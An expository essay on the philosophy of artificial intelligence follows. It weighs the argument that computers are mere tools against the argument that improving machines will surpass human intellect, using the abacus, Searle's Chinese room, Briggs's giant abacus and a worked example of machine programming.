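# Could improved tools, from the abacus to AI, become intellectually superior to humans?

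## The two arguments and the terms they use

People have long used devices to help them think. An abacus lets a shopkeeper add a column of figures too long to hold in the head. A pocket calculator does the same sum faster, and a computer does it faster still and can do many other jobs. Whether a later device of this kind could become intellectually superior to its users is a question in the philosophy of artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to build machines that do work that requires intelligence in humans. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* lists this question separately from whether machines can think at all. The two questions differ because a machine might think a little, as an insect perhaps does, without ever coming close to human intelligence.

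Writers who answer no usually begin from what a tool is, while those who answer yes usually begin from what a brain is. As a result, the two sides can argue for a long time without addressing each other's arguments.

### The tool argument

A tool is a thing a person uses to get a task done, where the person supplies the purpose. Halpern, in *No Ghost in the Machine*, puts the computer firmly in that class. A programmer who joined IBM in 1957, he calls the computer neither intelligent nor stupid, "any more than a hammer is", and warns readers not to take so obedient a servant for their peer or their superior. Robert Marks, an engineering professor at Baylor University, writes in Mind Matters' *Chicken Little AI Dystopians* that AI "is and will remain a tool", like fire or electricity. Written out in steps, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

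1. Fingers used for counting, abaci, calculators and computers are all instruments.
2. Improving an instrument makes it do its job better.
3. Doing a job better adds neither understanding (a grasp of what symbols mean and why a conclusion is true) nor purpose.
4. An intellectual superior would need understanding and purposes of its own.
5. So no improvement turns an instrument into the intellectual superior of its user.

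People often leave step 4 unstated, but the conclusion does not follow without it. A device with no understanding might still get better results than any human, and some people would call that superiority.

Most of the dispute is over step 3. An article in Mind Matters (2018) defends something like it with a joke. John buys tomatoes at two dollars a pound, drives them to market, sells them at one dollar a pound and loses money. His accountant tells him to buy a bigger truck. The article argues that a computer of any size only calculates, just as a truck of any size only hauls. The joke works because a bigger truck obviously wouldn't solve John's problem. But the article assumes that calculation is likewise the wrong kind of process for thinking, which is the point in dispute.

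Writers who accept step 3 do so for different reasons. Marks argues that computers can only follow algorithms, and that understanding and creativity are not algorithmic. An algorithm, such as long division, is a finite list of exact steps that completes a defined task. In *Jeffrey Shallit, a computer scientist, doesn’t know how computers work* (2020), the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor argues that every thought is about something, while computation has no meaning in itself. In *Machines (Humanly Constructed Artifacts) Cannot Think* (2015), the psychologist Arnold Trehub argues that no machine has a point of view, so human observers connect its symbols to things in the world. One of these reasons could be wrong without the others being wrong. If someone built a machine that did more than follow algorithms, Marks would lose his reason for accepting step 3, but Egnor might well keep his.

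The argument has no known single author. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could originate nothing. Madden's *Computers Are Probably Not Conscious, But Nobody Knows Why* traces a related argument, based on the open-ended flexibility of human reason, from Descartes through many later writers who share little else with him.

### Strong form and weak form

The strong form of the tool argument is that because computers are tools, no improvement can ever make them equal or superior to humans in intellect. Briggs takes this view in *The Limitations Of AI*, writing that no machine is capable of intellect, "even in theory".

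The weak form is only that improving a tool does not by itself produce an equal or superior agent, and that something else must be added. Bruiger (2018), in *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?*, comes close to this view. He thinks present programs carry only the intentions of their programmers, but finds it conceivable that a program will one day have intentions of its own.

The evidence that could count against the strong form depends on what its holder means by "superior". If the word means better results, a machine that outdid the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks would refute it. If the word means deeper understanding, and no performance could ever reveal understanding, then no test result is relevant and the question belongs to the philosophy of mind. Briggs seems to accept this in *Machines Can't Learn (Universals)*, where he would regard any part added to a wooden abacus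 to supply the knowing as just more wood. He may still be right, but he cannot cite a machine's failures in support of his view, since he would not count its successes against it.

The weak form looks easier to test, but it has content only if its holders decide beforehand what counts as more of the same (speed, size, number of parts) and what counts as an addition (a new procedure, say, or a source of goals). A counterexample would be a device that people only made bigger or faster, and that then became an agent or became generally superior to humans. Without a distinction made in advance, a defender can always find something new afterwards. If a program got much better once its makers gave it a memory, for example, the defender could answer that the memory was the "something else".

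### The improvement argument

The opposing view also fits into a few lines:

1. Human intellect is the work of a physical system, the brain.
2. People keep improving their machines.
3. No known barrier stops machines below the human level.
4. So, unless something halts the work, machines will reach the human level and pass it.

Harris gives a popular version in his 2016 TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* He challenges doubters to find the mistake in one of three assumptions: intelligence is information processing in physical systems, people will go on improving their machines, and humans are not at or near the peak of possible intelligence. He adds that the rate of progress does not matter, because any progress is enough to eventually produce machines more intelligent than humans.

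That last step doesn't follow, because machines could improve every year and still level off somewhere below us, just as the sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on rises forever without reaching 1. The premise about barriers has to rule this out. Harris supports it by pointing to the brain, which is made of atoms and has general intelligence, so physics cannot forbid a physical system from reaching the human level. This shows that *some* arrangement of matter can reach that level, but leaves open whether the machines people know how to build, improved in the ways people know how to improve them, would lead to such an arrangement.

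The philosopher David Chalmers makes a more careful argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will in time be able to emulate it (simulate its inner workings closely enough to roughly reproduce a person's behavior), and that such an emulation would be a human-level AI. He then sets out the three ways to resist this argument: deny that the brain is only a machine, that anyone will ever be able to emulate it, or that the emulation would be intelligent.

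Chalmers briefly answers several well-known objectors. The physicist Roger Penrose, for instance, thinks that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. But Penrose still takes these processes to be mechanical, so Chalmers replies that engineers might build a device that uses them too. Others object that an emulation might behave like us and understand nothing. Chalmers stipulates that, in his argument, intelligence means behaviour and the disposition to behave. A machine with apparently superintelligent output would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

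Emulation alone would only match human intelligence. Chalmers relies on the continuing advance of computer technology to conclude that machines will surpass it, and on an argument the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965 to conclude that they will far surpass it. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than humans at all such activities could design a better machine than humans can, and that machine could design a better one still. Chalmers qualifies his claims throughout with "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a loss of interest, or a deliberate decision to prevent such machines.

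Briggs rejects the premise that human intellect is the work of a physical system, because he thinks the intellect is not made of matter. Marks need not dispute that premise. He can deny the one about barriers, since he holds that computers cannot do anything non-algorithmic. The psychologist Steven Pinker instead attacks the tool argument's claim that a machine gains neither understanding nor purpose by working better. He explains knowledge as patterns in matter that correspond to the state of the world, reasoning as physical operations that preserve the correspondence, and purpose as control guided by the gap between how things are and a goal. By that standard, a thermostat has a trace of purpose. A defender of the tool argument will answer that the householder, not the thermostat, wants the room warm. Chalmers avoids this dispute with his stipulation, which drops the requirement that an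 intellectual superior must understand.

The weak form of the tool argument is compatible with the improvement argument. Chalmers, a leading defender of the improvement argument, does not count extra speed as extra intelligence, and he agreed that faster machines would not be enough. In 2010 he thought the main obstacle was software, since nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He expected people to find them, and only the strong form of the tool argument rules this out.

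### Superior in what sense

*Narrow superiority* means better results than the best humans at one task or a few. Nobody disputes that machines have it at some tasks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives calculation as a clear example, since no human can match a computer's speed or accuracy. *General superiority* means better results than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Chalmers similarly defines greater-than-human AI as AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and he admits that this definition assumes humans and machines can be compared on a common scale. *Superior understanding* means a better grasp than humans have of what symbols mean and why conclusions are true.

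A machine can plainly have narrow superiority without general superiority or understanding. It is much less clear whether it could have general superiority with no understanding at all. Those who think understanding is needed to cope with unfamiliar problems will expect such a machine to fail somewhere, but those who consider understanding an inner matter will not.

Two comparisons show how easily the sides talk past each other. The blog post *Yes, Your Brain Certainly Is a Computer* (2016) opens with an invented conversation in which one speaker reports that the Americans have built a flying machine. The other asks what kind of feathers it has, learns that it has none, and concludes that it cannot fly. The post is aimed at people who deny that the brain is a computer. Briggs makes the opposite comparison: cars travel much faster than people, but hardly anyone thinks this has made the car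 a kind of animal. The two writers would agree that the aeroplane flies without feathers and that the car outruns its driver without being alive. They disagree on whether intellect is like flying, which is a matter of what a thing does, or like being an animal, which no amount of speed confers, and neither comparison helps to decide between these views.

### What counts as an improvement

To "improve" a tool can mean making it do the same job better, as when a new calculator multiplies faster than the old one. The bigger truck is also this kind of improvement, and the tool argument is most convincing in such cases.

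Improving a tool can also mean giving it new jobs. A universal computer can carry out any algorithm that its memory and time allow, so its owner can give it a new job by loading another program, without changing the hardware. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Turing's work on such machines implies that all digital computers are equivalent apart from speed and memory. New hardware therefore can't do any job that the old hardware couldn't in principle have done, which supports those who see newer computers as only more powerful versions of the same tool. But the equivalence also means that what a computer has done so far is a poor guide to what it could do, because it may lack only a program that nobody has written yet.

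Lastly, an improvement can be an ability learned from data, without a programmer writing the rule. This is usually done with a neural network, a large web of simple arithmetical units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the products, applies a fixed function to the total and passes the result on. With inputs x₁ and x₂ and weights w₁ and w₂, the total is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. A training algorithm compares the network's final output with the right answer, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. In Halpern's example, nobody tells the program what a cat looks like, but after training on thousands of pictures it can sort cats from other things better than chance.

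He also grants that nobody may know which feature the program relies on, and that it could be something as silly as one pixel in the corner of every cat picture. Still, he argues that once investigators work out what goes on inside, people will see the program as just more software, and that a designer's failure to foresee an outcome does not show that the machine exercised judgment. Vacura (2025), in *More than a tool*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He divides the history of technology into five stages, from the stick to neural networks, and sees a significant break at the last one because these systems are partly autonomous, opaque to their users and unpredictable.

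Unpredictability seems weak evidence for Vacura's break, since the weather is unpredictable too. The better reason to treat learning as a special case is that people don't supply the method themselves. A programmer knew the method for long division and wrote it down. In the cat example, people supplied the training procedure, the pictures and the goal, but the method for telling a cat from a dog came out of the training. A contributor to the computer magazine Creative Computing argued in 1977 that if a computer does only what people tell it to do, the task is to work out how to tell it to learn.

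A language model is a neural network that its makers train to predict what comes next in text, and then usually train further to answer questions and to act. Given the words "the capital of France is", it produces a probability for each possible continuation. The senses of "improve" are hard to separate in a language model. Its makers improve it at one job, predicting text, and it also becomes usable for translation or for writing computer code, though nobody wrote a separate program for either. It is not obvious whether a larger model trained on more text is more of the same or has something added, and the weak form of the tool argument needs an answer to that question.

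An agent is a system that chooses its own steps towards a goal and acts on the results. A language model that answers a single question is hardly an agent, but it becomes one when connected to software that lets it run programs, read the output and try again. Some writers, including Bruiger, ask for more. He holds that a truly autonomous system must have its own values and needs, as an organism does. An organism mainly produces itself, while a machine makes something for someone else. He doubts that a tool could have all the abilities people hope for from general AI and still stay under control, because those abilities may require autonomy, and an autonomous system would pursue its own priorities.

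## Fingers and the abacus

A person who counts on her fingers uses part of her body as the instrument. The design podcast 99% Invisible lists fingers, toes, tally sticks and the abacus among the things that have served as calculators. To add 4 to 27, a child can say "28, 29, 30, 31", raise a finger at each number and stop when four are up. Her fingers show how many numbers she has counted. Everything else comes from her: the order of the number words, the decision to stop, and the knowledge that the last word is the answer. If she added 48 this way, she would run out of fingers four times and have to remember how many times that had happened.

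### A sum on the beads

With the Japanese abacus, or soroban, the user no longer has to do that remembering. *The Japanese Abacus* (Kojima, 1954), a handbook for English-speaking readers, describes the modern type. A wooden frame holds a row of rods, and a crossbar divides each rod into an upper and a lower part. Each rod has four beads below the bar, which count 1 each when the user pushes them up to it, and one bead above, which counts 5 when she pushes it down. One rod can therefore show any digit from 0 to 9. The user picks a rod for the units, and the rod to its left holds the tens.

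To add 27 and 48, she does the following:

1. She sets 27. On the tens rod she pushes up two 1-beads. On the units rod she brings down the 5-bead and pushes up two 1-beads.
2. She adds 4 tens. The tens rod has only two unused 1-beads, so she can't push up four. She recalls that 4 is 5 − 1, brings down the 5-bead and takes away one 1-bead. The abacus now reads 67.
3. She adds 8 units. The units rod shows 7 and has room for only 2 more. She recalls that 8 is 10 − 2, takes away two 1-beads and pushes up one 1-bead on the tens rod.
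4. She reads off 75.

She never worked out that 7 and 8 make 15. Kojima tells learners not to do such sums in their heads, but to recall the partner number and let the answer form on the board. Only five pairs of digits make ten and only two make five, so there is little to remember. The beads hold the running total and, because each rod has so few of them, they also show when the simplest move is impossible. The user supplies the two numbers, chooses the rule, makes every movement and reads the result. She also decides how large the number is, because the same beads would read 750 or 7.5 if she had picked a different rod for the units.

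This is slightly awkward for the tool argument, which says that only the user understands anything. She understands what the sum is for, but she needn't think about why "minus 2, plus 10" works, and Kojima attributes much of a good operator's speed to not thinking about it. During the sum, she is mostly following an algorithm herself. The roboticist Hans Moravec explains that beads and cogwheels are so effective at arithmetic because they encode only the few bits of information that the calculation uses, and none of the millions of other processes in a brain. He adds that those other processes sometimes help. For example, people guess the next digit in a long division from a sense of proportion, while a mechanical calculator has to find it slowly by repeated subtraction.

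### Practice with and without the tool

Some abacus users can calculate without the device. The Japanese licensing examination includes mental calculation, in which candidates picture an abacus and move the imaginary beads by the usual rules. Kojima reports in a handbook on the abacus that at a national contest in 1952 a master operator, Yoshio Kojima, solved 50 division problems this way in 78.4 seconds, with five to seven digits in each divisor and dividend. He then added ten ten-digit numbers in 13.6 seconds. The abacus federations, which were hardly neutral, gave a lot of help with the handbook, but it seems clear enough that trained people could calculate very fast without an abacus.

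It is hard to say what the physical abacus contributes in such a case. At first it provides a memory and a visible layout, but after enough practice the user's own memory can provide both. Levinson (2023) argues in *On Cognitive Artifacts* that such tools couple so closely with the mind that they act like a brain prosthesis. This describes an ordinary abacus well but the imagined one less well, because using a prosthesis doesn't usually teach people to do without it.

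Practice with a pocket calculator has no such effect. Without the calculator, the user has only the arithmetic she knew before. This worried many teachers. Simanaitis (2023) cites figures from Ohio, where in 1975 one in five schools used calculators in lessons and one in three had forbidden them. By 1980 the US National Council of Teachers of Mathematics was recommending calculators at all grade levels. Simanaitis notes that people now raise the same objection to ChatGPT.

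Leibniz, who designed a calculating machine in the seventeenth century, would have seen the loss of skill as the machine's purpose. Antikythera's *The Prehistory of Computation* quotes his complaint that excellent men should not waste their time on calculation when "any peasant" with a machine could do it just as accurately. Leibniz's peasant and a trained abacus user could give equally correct answers with their tools, so one would have to test them without the tools to see the difference in skill.

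### The Tokyo contest of 1946

In November 1946 the US Army newspaper *Stars and Stripes* sponsored a contest in Tokyo between an abacus and an electric calculating machine. Kiyoshi Matsuzaki, a champion operator from the savings bureau of the Japanese postal ministry, used the abacus. Private Thomas Nathan Wood, who had won a contest for the best calculator operator in Japan, used the machine. Kojima and History of Information's *A Soroban Beats an Electric Calculator* date the Tokyo contest to 12 November. The Slide Rule Museum's *The $1 Lightning Calculator* gives 11 November, which fits better with a press report that it happened on a Monday.

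Matsuzaki won by four points to one, taking addition, subtraction, division and a mixed round, while Wood took multiplication. The margins varied a lot. In the first heat of addition, with fifty numbers of three to six digits, Matsuzaki needed about 75 seconds and Wood two minutes. In the mixed round they finished within six seconds of each other, but only Matsuzaki got everything right. Kojima's table also lists Wood as the winner of a multiplication heat in which Matsuzaki was faster and got as many answers right, so the table or the scoring may contain a mistake. A newspaper caption, *Ancient Machine Wins*, put the abacus about 30 seconds ahead on average, but the times in Kojima's table give an average lead of about 17 seconds.

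The type of problem explains much of the result. Wood had to key in every number before his machine could add it. On an abacus, entering a number and adding it are the same movement, so the addition round largely tested how fast a person could enter numbers. In a long multiplication, the machine does more of the work once the operator has keyed in the figures. A committee of the Japanese Chamber of Commerce estimated that a top abacus operator was faster than the machine at multiplication and division up to about ten total digits, matched it between ten and twelve, and fell further behind with each digit after that.

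The operator matters at least as much. The committee thought that an average student who started in his teens would need two years of practice, at an hour a day, to earn a first-grade licence. In 1965, about 5,000 of the 55,000 people who tried for one succeeded. According to a University of Toronto course page, people who are good with an abacus can add and subtract faster on it than on a 1980s pocket calculator, but most people multiply faster on the calculator. If the army had chosen two beginners and given each an hour's instruction, the electric machine might well have won.

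The winner was a person with an abacus and years of training, although newspapers reported that the abacus had beaten the machine. Any intellectual ability the contest measured belonged to the person and the abacus together. A similar question of credit arises when someone testing a language model has to decide whether to let it use a calculator.

The abacus had also improved, surprisingly, by losing beads. According to Kojima, the soroban long had two beads above the bar and five below, but it lost an upper bead towards the end of the nineteenth century and a lower one around 1920. Having fewer beads helped because the user's fingers and attention limited the speed of calculation. A new method of division also spared users from having to memorise a difficult table.

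### Briggs's wooden machine

In his two-part essay *The Abacus As Brain*, the statistician William Briggs imagines improving an abacus by adding beads without limit. The essay dates from about September 2017 or earlier, because his post *What Neural Nets Really Are* links to both parts, and a reader's comment below that post describes an interview of 15 September 2017 as recent. Briggs says Part I showed that computing quickly does not amount to knowing anything. Part II, *Machines Can't Learn (Universals)*, gives the thought experiment in full.

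Briggs starts with a giant abacus that has extra levers and steam-driven gears. Someone slides the beads into a position that stands for a Chinese word, and the gears move other beads into the position for its Nepali equivalent. With more beads, it can handle sentences. Then the machine "learns". A bead slides up after each successful translation and down after each failure, while a mechanism tries different settings to raise the score. In time the abacus translates texts it has never received. Briggs adds that it could imitate an animal if it had wheels.

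Briggs argues that the abacus remains a pile of wood throughout all this. It may be useful, but so is a lawn mower, which nobody credits with an intellect. On his account, an electronic computer running a neural network is the same machine made smaller and faster. In *What Neural Nets Really Are*, he reduces the network to a single weight of 2, which turns an input of 7 into 14. He argues that adding more weights will never produce intelligence, just as a pipe organ is no more alive than a flute. In *The Limitations Of AI*, he asks the reader to write each successive state of a computer on its own sheet of paper and flip through the stack like a flip book. He argues that anyone who thinks the computer is conscious has to explain why the paper isn't.

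Learning by moving beads is a real technique. In the early 1960s the British researcher Donald Michie built a machine out of matchboxes that played noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). Each box represented a position in the game and contained beads whose colours represented possible moves. The operator drew a bead at random and made that move. After a win the operator added beads of the colours drawn, and after a loss took some away, so the good moves became more likely. In the MetaFilter thread *How well do matchboxes learn?* (2017), one commenter objects to the word "learn", arguing that the people with the matchboxes are only refining an algorithm by trial and error. Briggs would presumably agree. But whatever the process is called, nobody had to know the good moves beforehand, as with the program that sorts cat pictures.

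Briggs is right that wood and silicon should not differ here, and many of his opponents would agree. If running a program gave an electronic computer understanding, running the same program on a wooden one would too. Briggs concludes that neither machine understands, but someone convinced that the electronic one does could equally conclude that both do. He needs a reason to start from the claim that the wooden machine doesn't understand, and his reason is that a wooden machine with an intellect would be absurd. One reader called this an argument from personal incredulity.

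The idea may seem absurd partly because we picture something too small. Briggs's *Think You Can Simulate A Brain?* puts the number of connections in a human brain at 100 trillion. The common type of abacus Kojima describes has 21 rods in a frame about 12 inches by 2. With one rod per connection, enough to store a single digit, the frames laid side by side would cover about 74,000 square kilometres, nearly the area of Scotland, even without the gears. Briggs replies that size is no limitation in a thought experiment, which is fair. But nobody has any experience of working machines on that scale, so our intuitions about what a pile of wood could do aren't very reliable.

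"Pile of wood" also describes the machine's material but leaves out its arrangement. A wooden clock can keep time because of how its wood is arranged. Understanding might depend on arrangement in the same way, but calling the machine a pile of wood doesn't show whether it does.

### The Chinese room

The translation example comes from the philosopher John Searle's 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He matches the characters to the rulebook by their shapes and passes back the characters it specifies. The rules are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, yet he doesn't know what any of the characters mean. Since he has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concludes that running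 a program cannot be enough for understanding. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle bases the argument on the single principle that syntax, the rules for handling symbols, is not sufficient for semantics, what the symbols mean.

The best-known reply is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the characters and the paper he works on. On this view, the whole system understands Chinese, just as a brain can understand Chinese though no single part of it does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese.

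Calculating on an imagined abacus is a small, real example of memorising such a rulebook, far-fetched as that sounds. A master operator has the frame, the beads and the rules in her head, but she doesn't understand why the rules work just by having them there, which supports Searle. Defenders of the systems reply can answer that the man now has two systems in his head, and that only the English-speaking one is reporting when he says he understands nothing. That is a strange thing to believe, but a man who can discuss anything in Chinese without his own opinions or memories affecting what he says is already so strange that intuition may be a poor guide to him.

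Opinions of the argument differ widely. Harnad, in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, recalls that when the paper reached the journal he edited, it looked to him like one more tedious "Granny Objection" to the idea that people are computers. He later wrote about what the argument gets right and wrong. Hauser (1997), in *Searle's Chinese Box*, calls it a dud and argues that it misses the claim that computers can think. A post on the linguistics blog Language Log, *Searle's "Chinese room" and the enigma of understanding*, holds that it proved nothing conclusive about AI.

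Even if Searle is right, his Chinese room is evidence only against tools having superior understanding. He stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, and a better rulebook could improve them.

*Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* also argues that nothing is a computer in itself, because someone has to assign a meaning to its physical states. The ordinary abacus is a good example, since its beads mean 75 or 750 depending on which rod the user picked for the units. Briggs's abacus on wheels is a harder case. If the position of its beads steers it around a table leg, that position affects where the machine goes whether or not anyone reads it. Searle would say that the wood and the gears do the steering and that the "program" is only our description of them, but someone could describe a brain in the same way.

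### Neurons, moving beads and slow minds

One of Briggs's readers suggested replacing "beads" with "neurons" and "abacus" with "brain", then asked how complex a clump of tissue must be before it becomes conscious. The reader believes that human consciousness involves a miracle, so he was not trying to defend AI. A single neuron understands no more Chinese than a bead does. If it followed that no number of neurons together could understand anything, then no brain could either. Anyone who accepts the argument about beads but thinks that people understand things has to explain what makes neurons different.

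Searle answers that the biology matters. A computer simulation of digestion doesn't digest anything, and in his view a simulation of a brain doesn't understand anything. But his answer allows that people might build a device with the same powers as neurons, and that device would understand. His argument therefore applies to programs, and it can't establish the strong form of the tool argument for every possible machine. Briggs's belief that the intellect is not wholly material avoids this objection, since neurons alone would then not be enough either. It also makes the giant abacus unnecessary, because an abacus can't have an intellect if no arrangement of matter can.

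Another reader, Sander van der Wal, complained that an abacus has nothing to move its beads. A person moves them and provides "the smarts", whereas a computer has a control unit that carries out one instruction after another. He is right about the sum of 27 and 48, where the user chose and made every move. Briggs gives his machine gears to do both, which makes it a wooden computer. Some readers may be sure that it understands nothing because they are still picturing an ordinary abacus, which a person has to operate.

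The gears also matter for the weak form of the tool argument. To get from a soroban to Briggs's machine, a builder has to add one mechanism that selects the moves and another that changes the settings after a failure, rather than just more beads. Even if the machine understood Chinese, it would not be an example of a tool that became an intellect just by getting bigger.

A reader called Sean Inglis imagined an enormous, very fast computer that gives a decent impression of self-awareness, then slowed it down until it took one step a week. He asked at what point it would be certain that the machine was just inert copper and silicon. Briggs can't answer that this happens when the machine gets slow enough, because he insists that speed makes no difference. In *The Limitations Of AI* he accepts that if the fast electronic computer is alive, the clunky wooden one must be alive too, at a slower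 rate.

The same goes for people. If every process in someone's brain ran a million times slower, a one-second thought would take eleven and a half days, and a visitor would see nothing that looked like thinking. Another reader, Fr. John Rickert, offered a comparison that favours Briggs. A film appears to show continuous motion, though its separate frames contain none, and perhaps the fast computer likewise only appears to have a mind. But brain activity also consists of small events that don't look like thoughts individually, and we don't usually conclude that our thoughts are an illusion.

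### The grasp of universals

According to Briggs, humans, unlike wood, can grasp universals, truths that hold everywhere and always. For example, for any natural numbers, if A is greater than B and B is greater than C, then A is greater than C. An abacus could test this for three particular numbers, but nobody could build one large enough to test them all. A person sees immediately that the rule holds for every number, which Briggs describes as an experience of the infinite. Mind Matters' *The Mind Is the Opposite of a Computer* (2020) likewise claims that abstract thought is immaterial and cannot arise from any bodily organ.

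But people don't test all the numbers either. They can give a short proof:

- A is greater than B, so A = B + m, where m is at least 1.
- B is greater than C, so B = C + n, where n is at least 1.
- So A = C + n + m, which is greater than C.

These few symbols cover infinitely many numbers, and a machine can store them and check each step, so having a limited number of beads does not stop it from proving things about all numbers. One of Briggs's readers raised a similar case, pointing out that any computer has a smallest fraction it can hold, although there is no smallest fraction above zero. Another, who agreed with Briggs overall, replied that a computer can still produce a proof that there isn't one. The first reader answered that such programs only check proofs that people have written, but programs that search for proofs have existed since the 1950s.

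Briggs could reply that proving a truth is different from grasping it. He may be right, but this only repeats his original claim that no position of beads amounts to understanding, and the infinity of the numbers adds no support for it. He borrows a better argument from the philosopher James Ross. As Briggs summarizes it, all intellectual thought is about meaning, and no physical process gives meaning to anything, so the intellect is not a physical process.

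An abacus roughly illustrates Ross's reason for the step about physical processes. An abacus has a limited number of rods, so there is a largest sum it can hold. Its behaviour fits the rule of addition, but it fits equally well a rule that matches addition up to that sum and gives 5 for everything beyond it. Nothing in its physical makeup determines which rule it is following. Ross argues that a person who adds definitely means addition, so something about her thought cannot be physical.

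But a person's brain is limited too, and she has only ever done a limited number of sums. The philosopher Saul Kripke made this puzzle famous by asking what fact about someone makes it true that she means addition and not some other rule that fits all her past answers. Ross takes it as certain that she means addition, and infers that something beyond the physical must explain it. A materialist can agree that she means addition and look for the explanation in how her brain works or how she corrects her mistakes, or can accept that human meaning is a little less definite than it feels. Philosophers have not agreed on an answer, so Ross's argument can't be dismissed, but its main premise is about as controversial as its conclusion.

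## The lawn mower and the programmable computer

Briggs's essay on the giant abacus uses the lawn mower to show that a thing can be useful without having an intellect. He is right about that, but the example doesn't show that a computer is to thinking what a mower is to gardening, or that a better computer will only ever be a better tool of the same kind.

Suppose an ordinary mower cuts 1,000 square metres of grass in an hour, and engineers make it a thousand times faster, so that it cuts a square kilometre in an hour. A man with a scythe, working at the traditional rate of an acre a day, would need about eight months to cut that much. Both mowers are far better than any human at cutting grass. But even if the fast one were made another thousand times faster, it still couldn't trim a hedge or distinguish a lawn from a bed of tulips, and a person would still have to want the grass short.

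### A mower that steers itself

A robotic mower is a harder case. The owner marks the edge of the lawn, with a buried wire or by satellite positioning, and sets the mowing hours. A typical advanced model leaves its charging station on schedule, keeps a map of the lawn, turns away when a sensor detects an obstacle and returns when the battery runs low. This makes it a very modest kind of agent, because the owner still sets the goal but no longer directs each step.

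The robotic mower still only cuts grass, often more slowly than a person pushing a good petrol mower. But it has sensors, a small computer and a program, all of which the older mower lacked. These additions, rather than faster blades, made it an agent, as we would expect from the weak form of the tool argument.

Halpern would probably say that the additions changed less than they seem to. Writing about military robots, he denies that any robot makes a decision. Either the designer decides in advance, calmly and with time for testing, or the user decides on the spot, knowing the circumstances better but perhaps in a panic. On this view, a mower that turns away from a child's shoe is carrying out a decision that its designer made years before. That fits a rule such as "turn when something presses the bumper", but it fits the choice of route less well, because the designer never saw this garden.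 She decided on a method for choosing routes, and the method, the map and the battery together determine which way the mower goes.

People may also doubt that machines could be much more than mowers because of the machines they know. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) points out that a man sees thousands of machines, nearly all of them ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for a slightly different one, so he naturally concludes that all machines have to be like that. Turing compares him to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

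### Degree and kind

Even if no single small improvement turns a tool into something else, many of them together might, just as people go bald although the loss of one hair never makes the difference. But a large enough improvement doesn't always produce something new, as the thousandfold mower shows, because only some quantities have a threshold.

Turing gives the example of an atomic pile, an early form of nuclear reactor. A neutron that enters the pile can split an atom, which releases more neutrons. If each neutron leads on average to k new ones, a single neutron from outside produces a total of 1 + k + k² + k³ + … neutrons, including itself. When k is below 1, this total is 1/(1 − k), which gives 2 neutrons when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. Once k passes 1, the sum has no limit, and Turing says the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. A builder can raise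 k past 1 by making the pile bigger, because a smaller share of the neutrons then escapes through the surface before splitting an atom.

A bigger atomic pile is just more of the same material, yet it behaves quite differently. Turing then compares neutrons to ideas. He thinks most human minds are below the critical size, so an idea put to them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply, but that in a few minds one idea sets off a whole theory. He asks whether people could build a machine that does the same, and admits that the comparison is not a convincing argument that they could.

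It does show that "only a difference of degree" can't settle the matter alone. But anyone who expects a threshold in a particular device needs to explain what would produce it. Neutrons in the pile release more neutrons, but cutting grass doesn't cause more grass to be cut, so there is no reason to expect a critical size of mower. I. J. Good proposed a mechanism of the right general kind, in which machines design better machines. For it to work, its own version of k must stay at 1 or above, with each generation finding at least as much to improve as the one before, and Good's reasoning doesn't establish that.

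### Six times seven

Apart from any difference in speed, a computer differs from a mower because it can be programmed to do different tasks. A circuit that can only add shows the contrast. In binary notation, which uses only the digits 0 and 1, such a circuit needs few rules. Given two digits, it writes 1 in the right-hand column if exactly one of them is 1, and carries a 1 to the left if both are. A chain of these circuits, with a little extra wiring for the carries, can add numbers of any length, but calculating anything other than a sum requires another circuit.

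Clever people can do a surprising amount with a device that only adds. Charles Babbage designed his Difference Engine to produce mathematical tables by addition alone. To make a table of squares, the operator starts with the square 1, the step 3 and the constant 2. Adding the step to the square gives 4, and adding the constant to the step gives 5. The next additions give 9 and 7, then 16 and 9, and so on. Lovelace observes in *Notes by the Translator* that the machine could "do nothing but add", and that a person had to work out the starting numbers beforehand. However fast it ran, it would have been in the same position as the fast mower.

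A programmable computer also reads instructions. Turing describes it as having three parts: a store for numbers and instructions, a unit that carries out single operations, and a control that sees to it that the operations happen in the right order. Suppose the store has three boxes, with 6 in box A, 7 in box B and 0 in box C. The following program multiplies 6 by 7:

1. If box B holds 0, go to instruction 5.
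2. Add the number in box A to the number in box C.
3. Take 1 away from box B.
4. Go back to instruction 1.
5. Stop.

After one round, box C holds 6 and box B holds 6. Box C then goes through 12, 18, 24, 30 and 36 while box B counts down, and after the seventh round C holds 42 and B holds 0. Instruction 1 now sends control to the end. The machine has carried out 30 instructions from a list of five.

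Instruction 2 can use the same adding circuit as before. The new abilities come from instruction 1, which lets an earlier result determine what happens next, and instruction 4, which lets the machine use the same few lines again. Turing compares this to a mother who wants her son Tommy to call at the cobbler's every morning until her shoes are ready. She could ask him each day, or she could pin up one notice in the hall with instructions to call there every morning and to destroy the notice once he brings the shoes home.

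A programmer can make the machine divide by changing the list, without changing the wiring, whereas no list of instructions would turn a mower into a hedge trimmer. She puts 42 in box C, 6 in box A and 0 in box B. Instruction 1 now reads "If C is smaller than A, go to instruction 5", instruction 2 takes A away from C, and instruction 3 adds 1 to B. The machine stops with 7 in box B.

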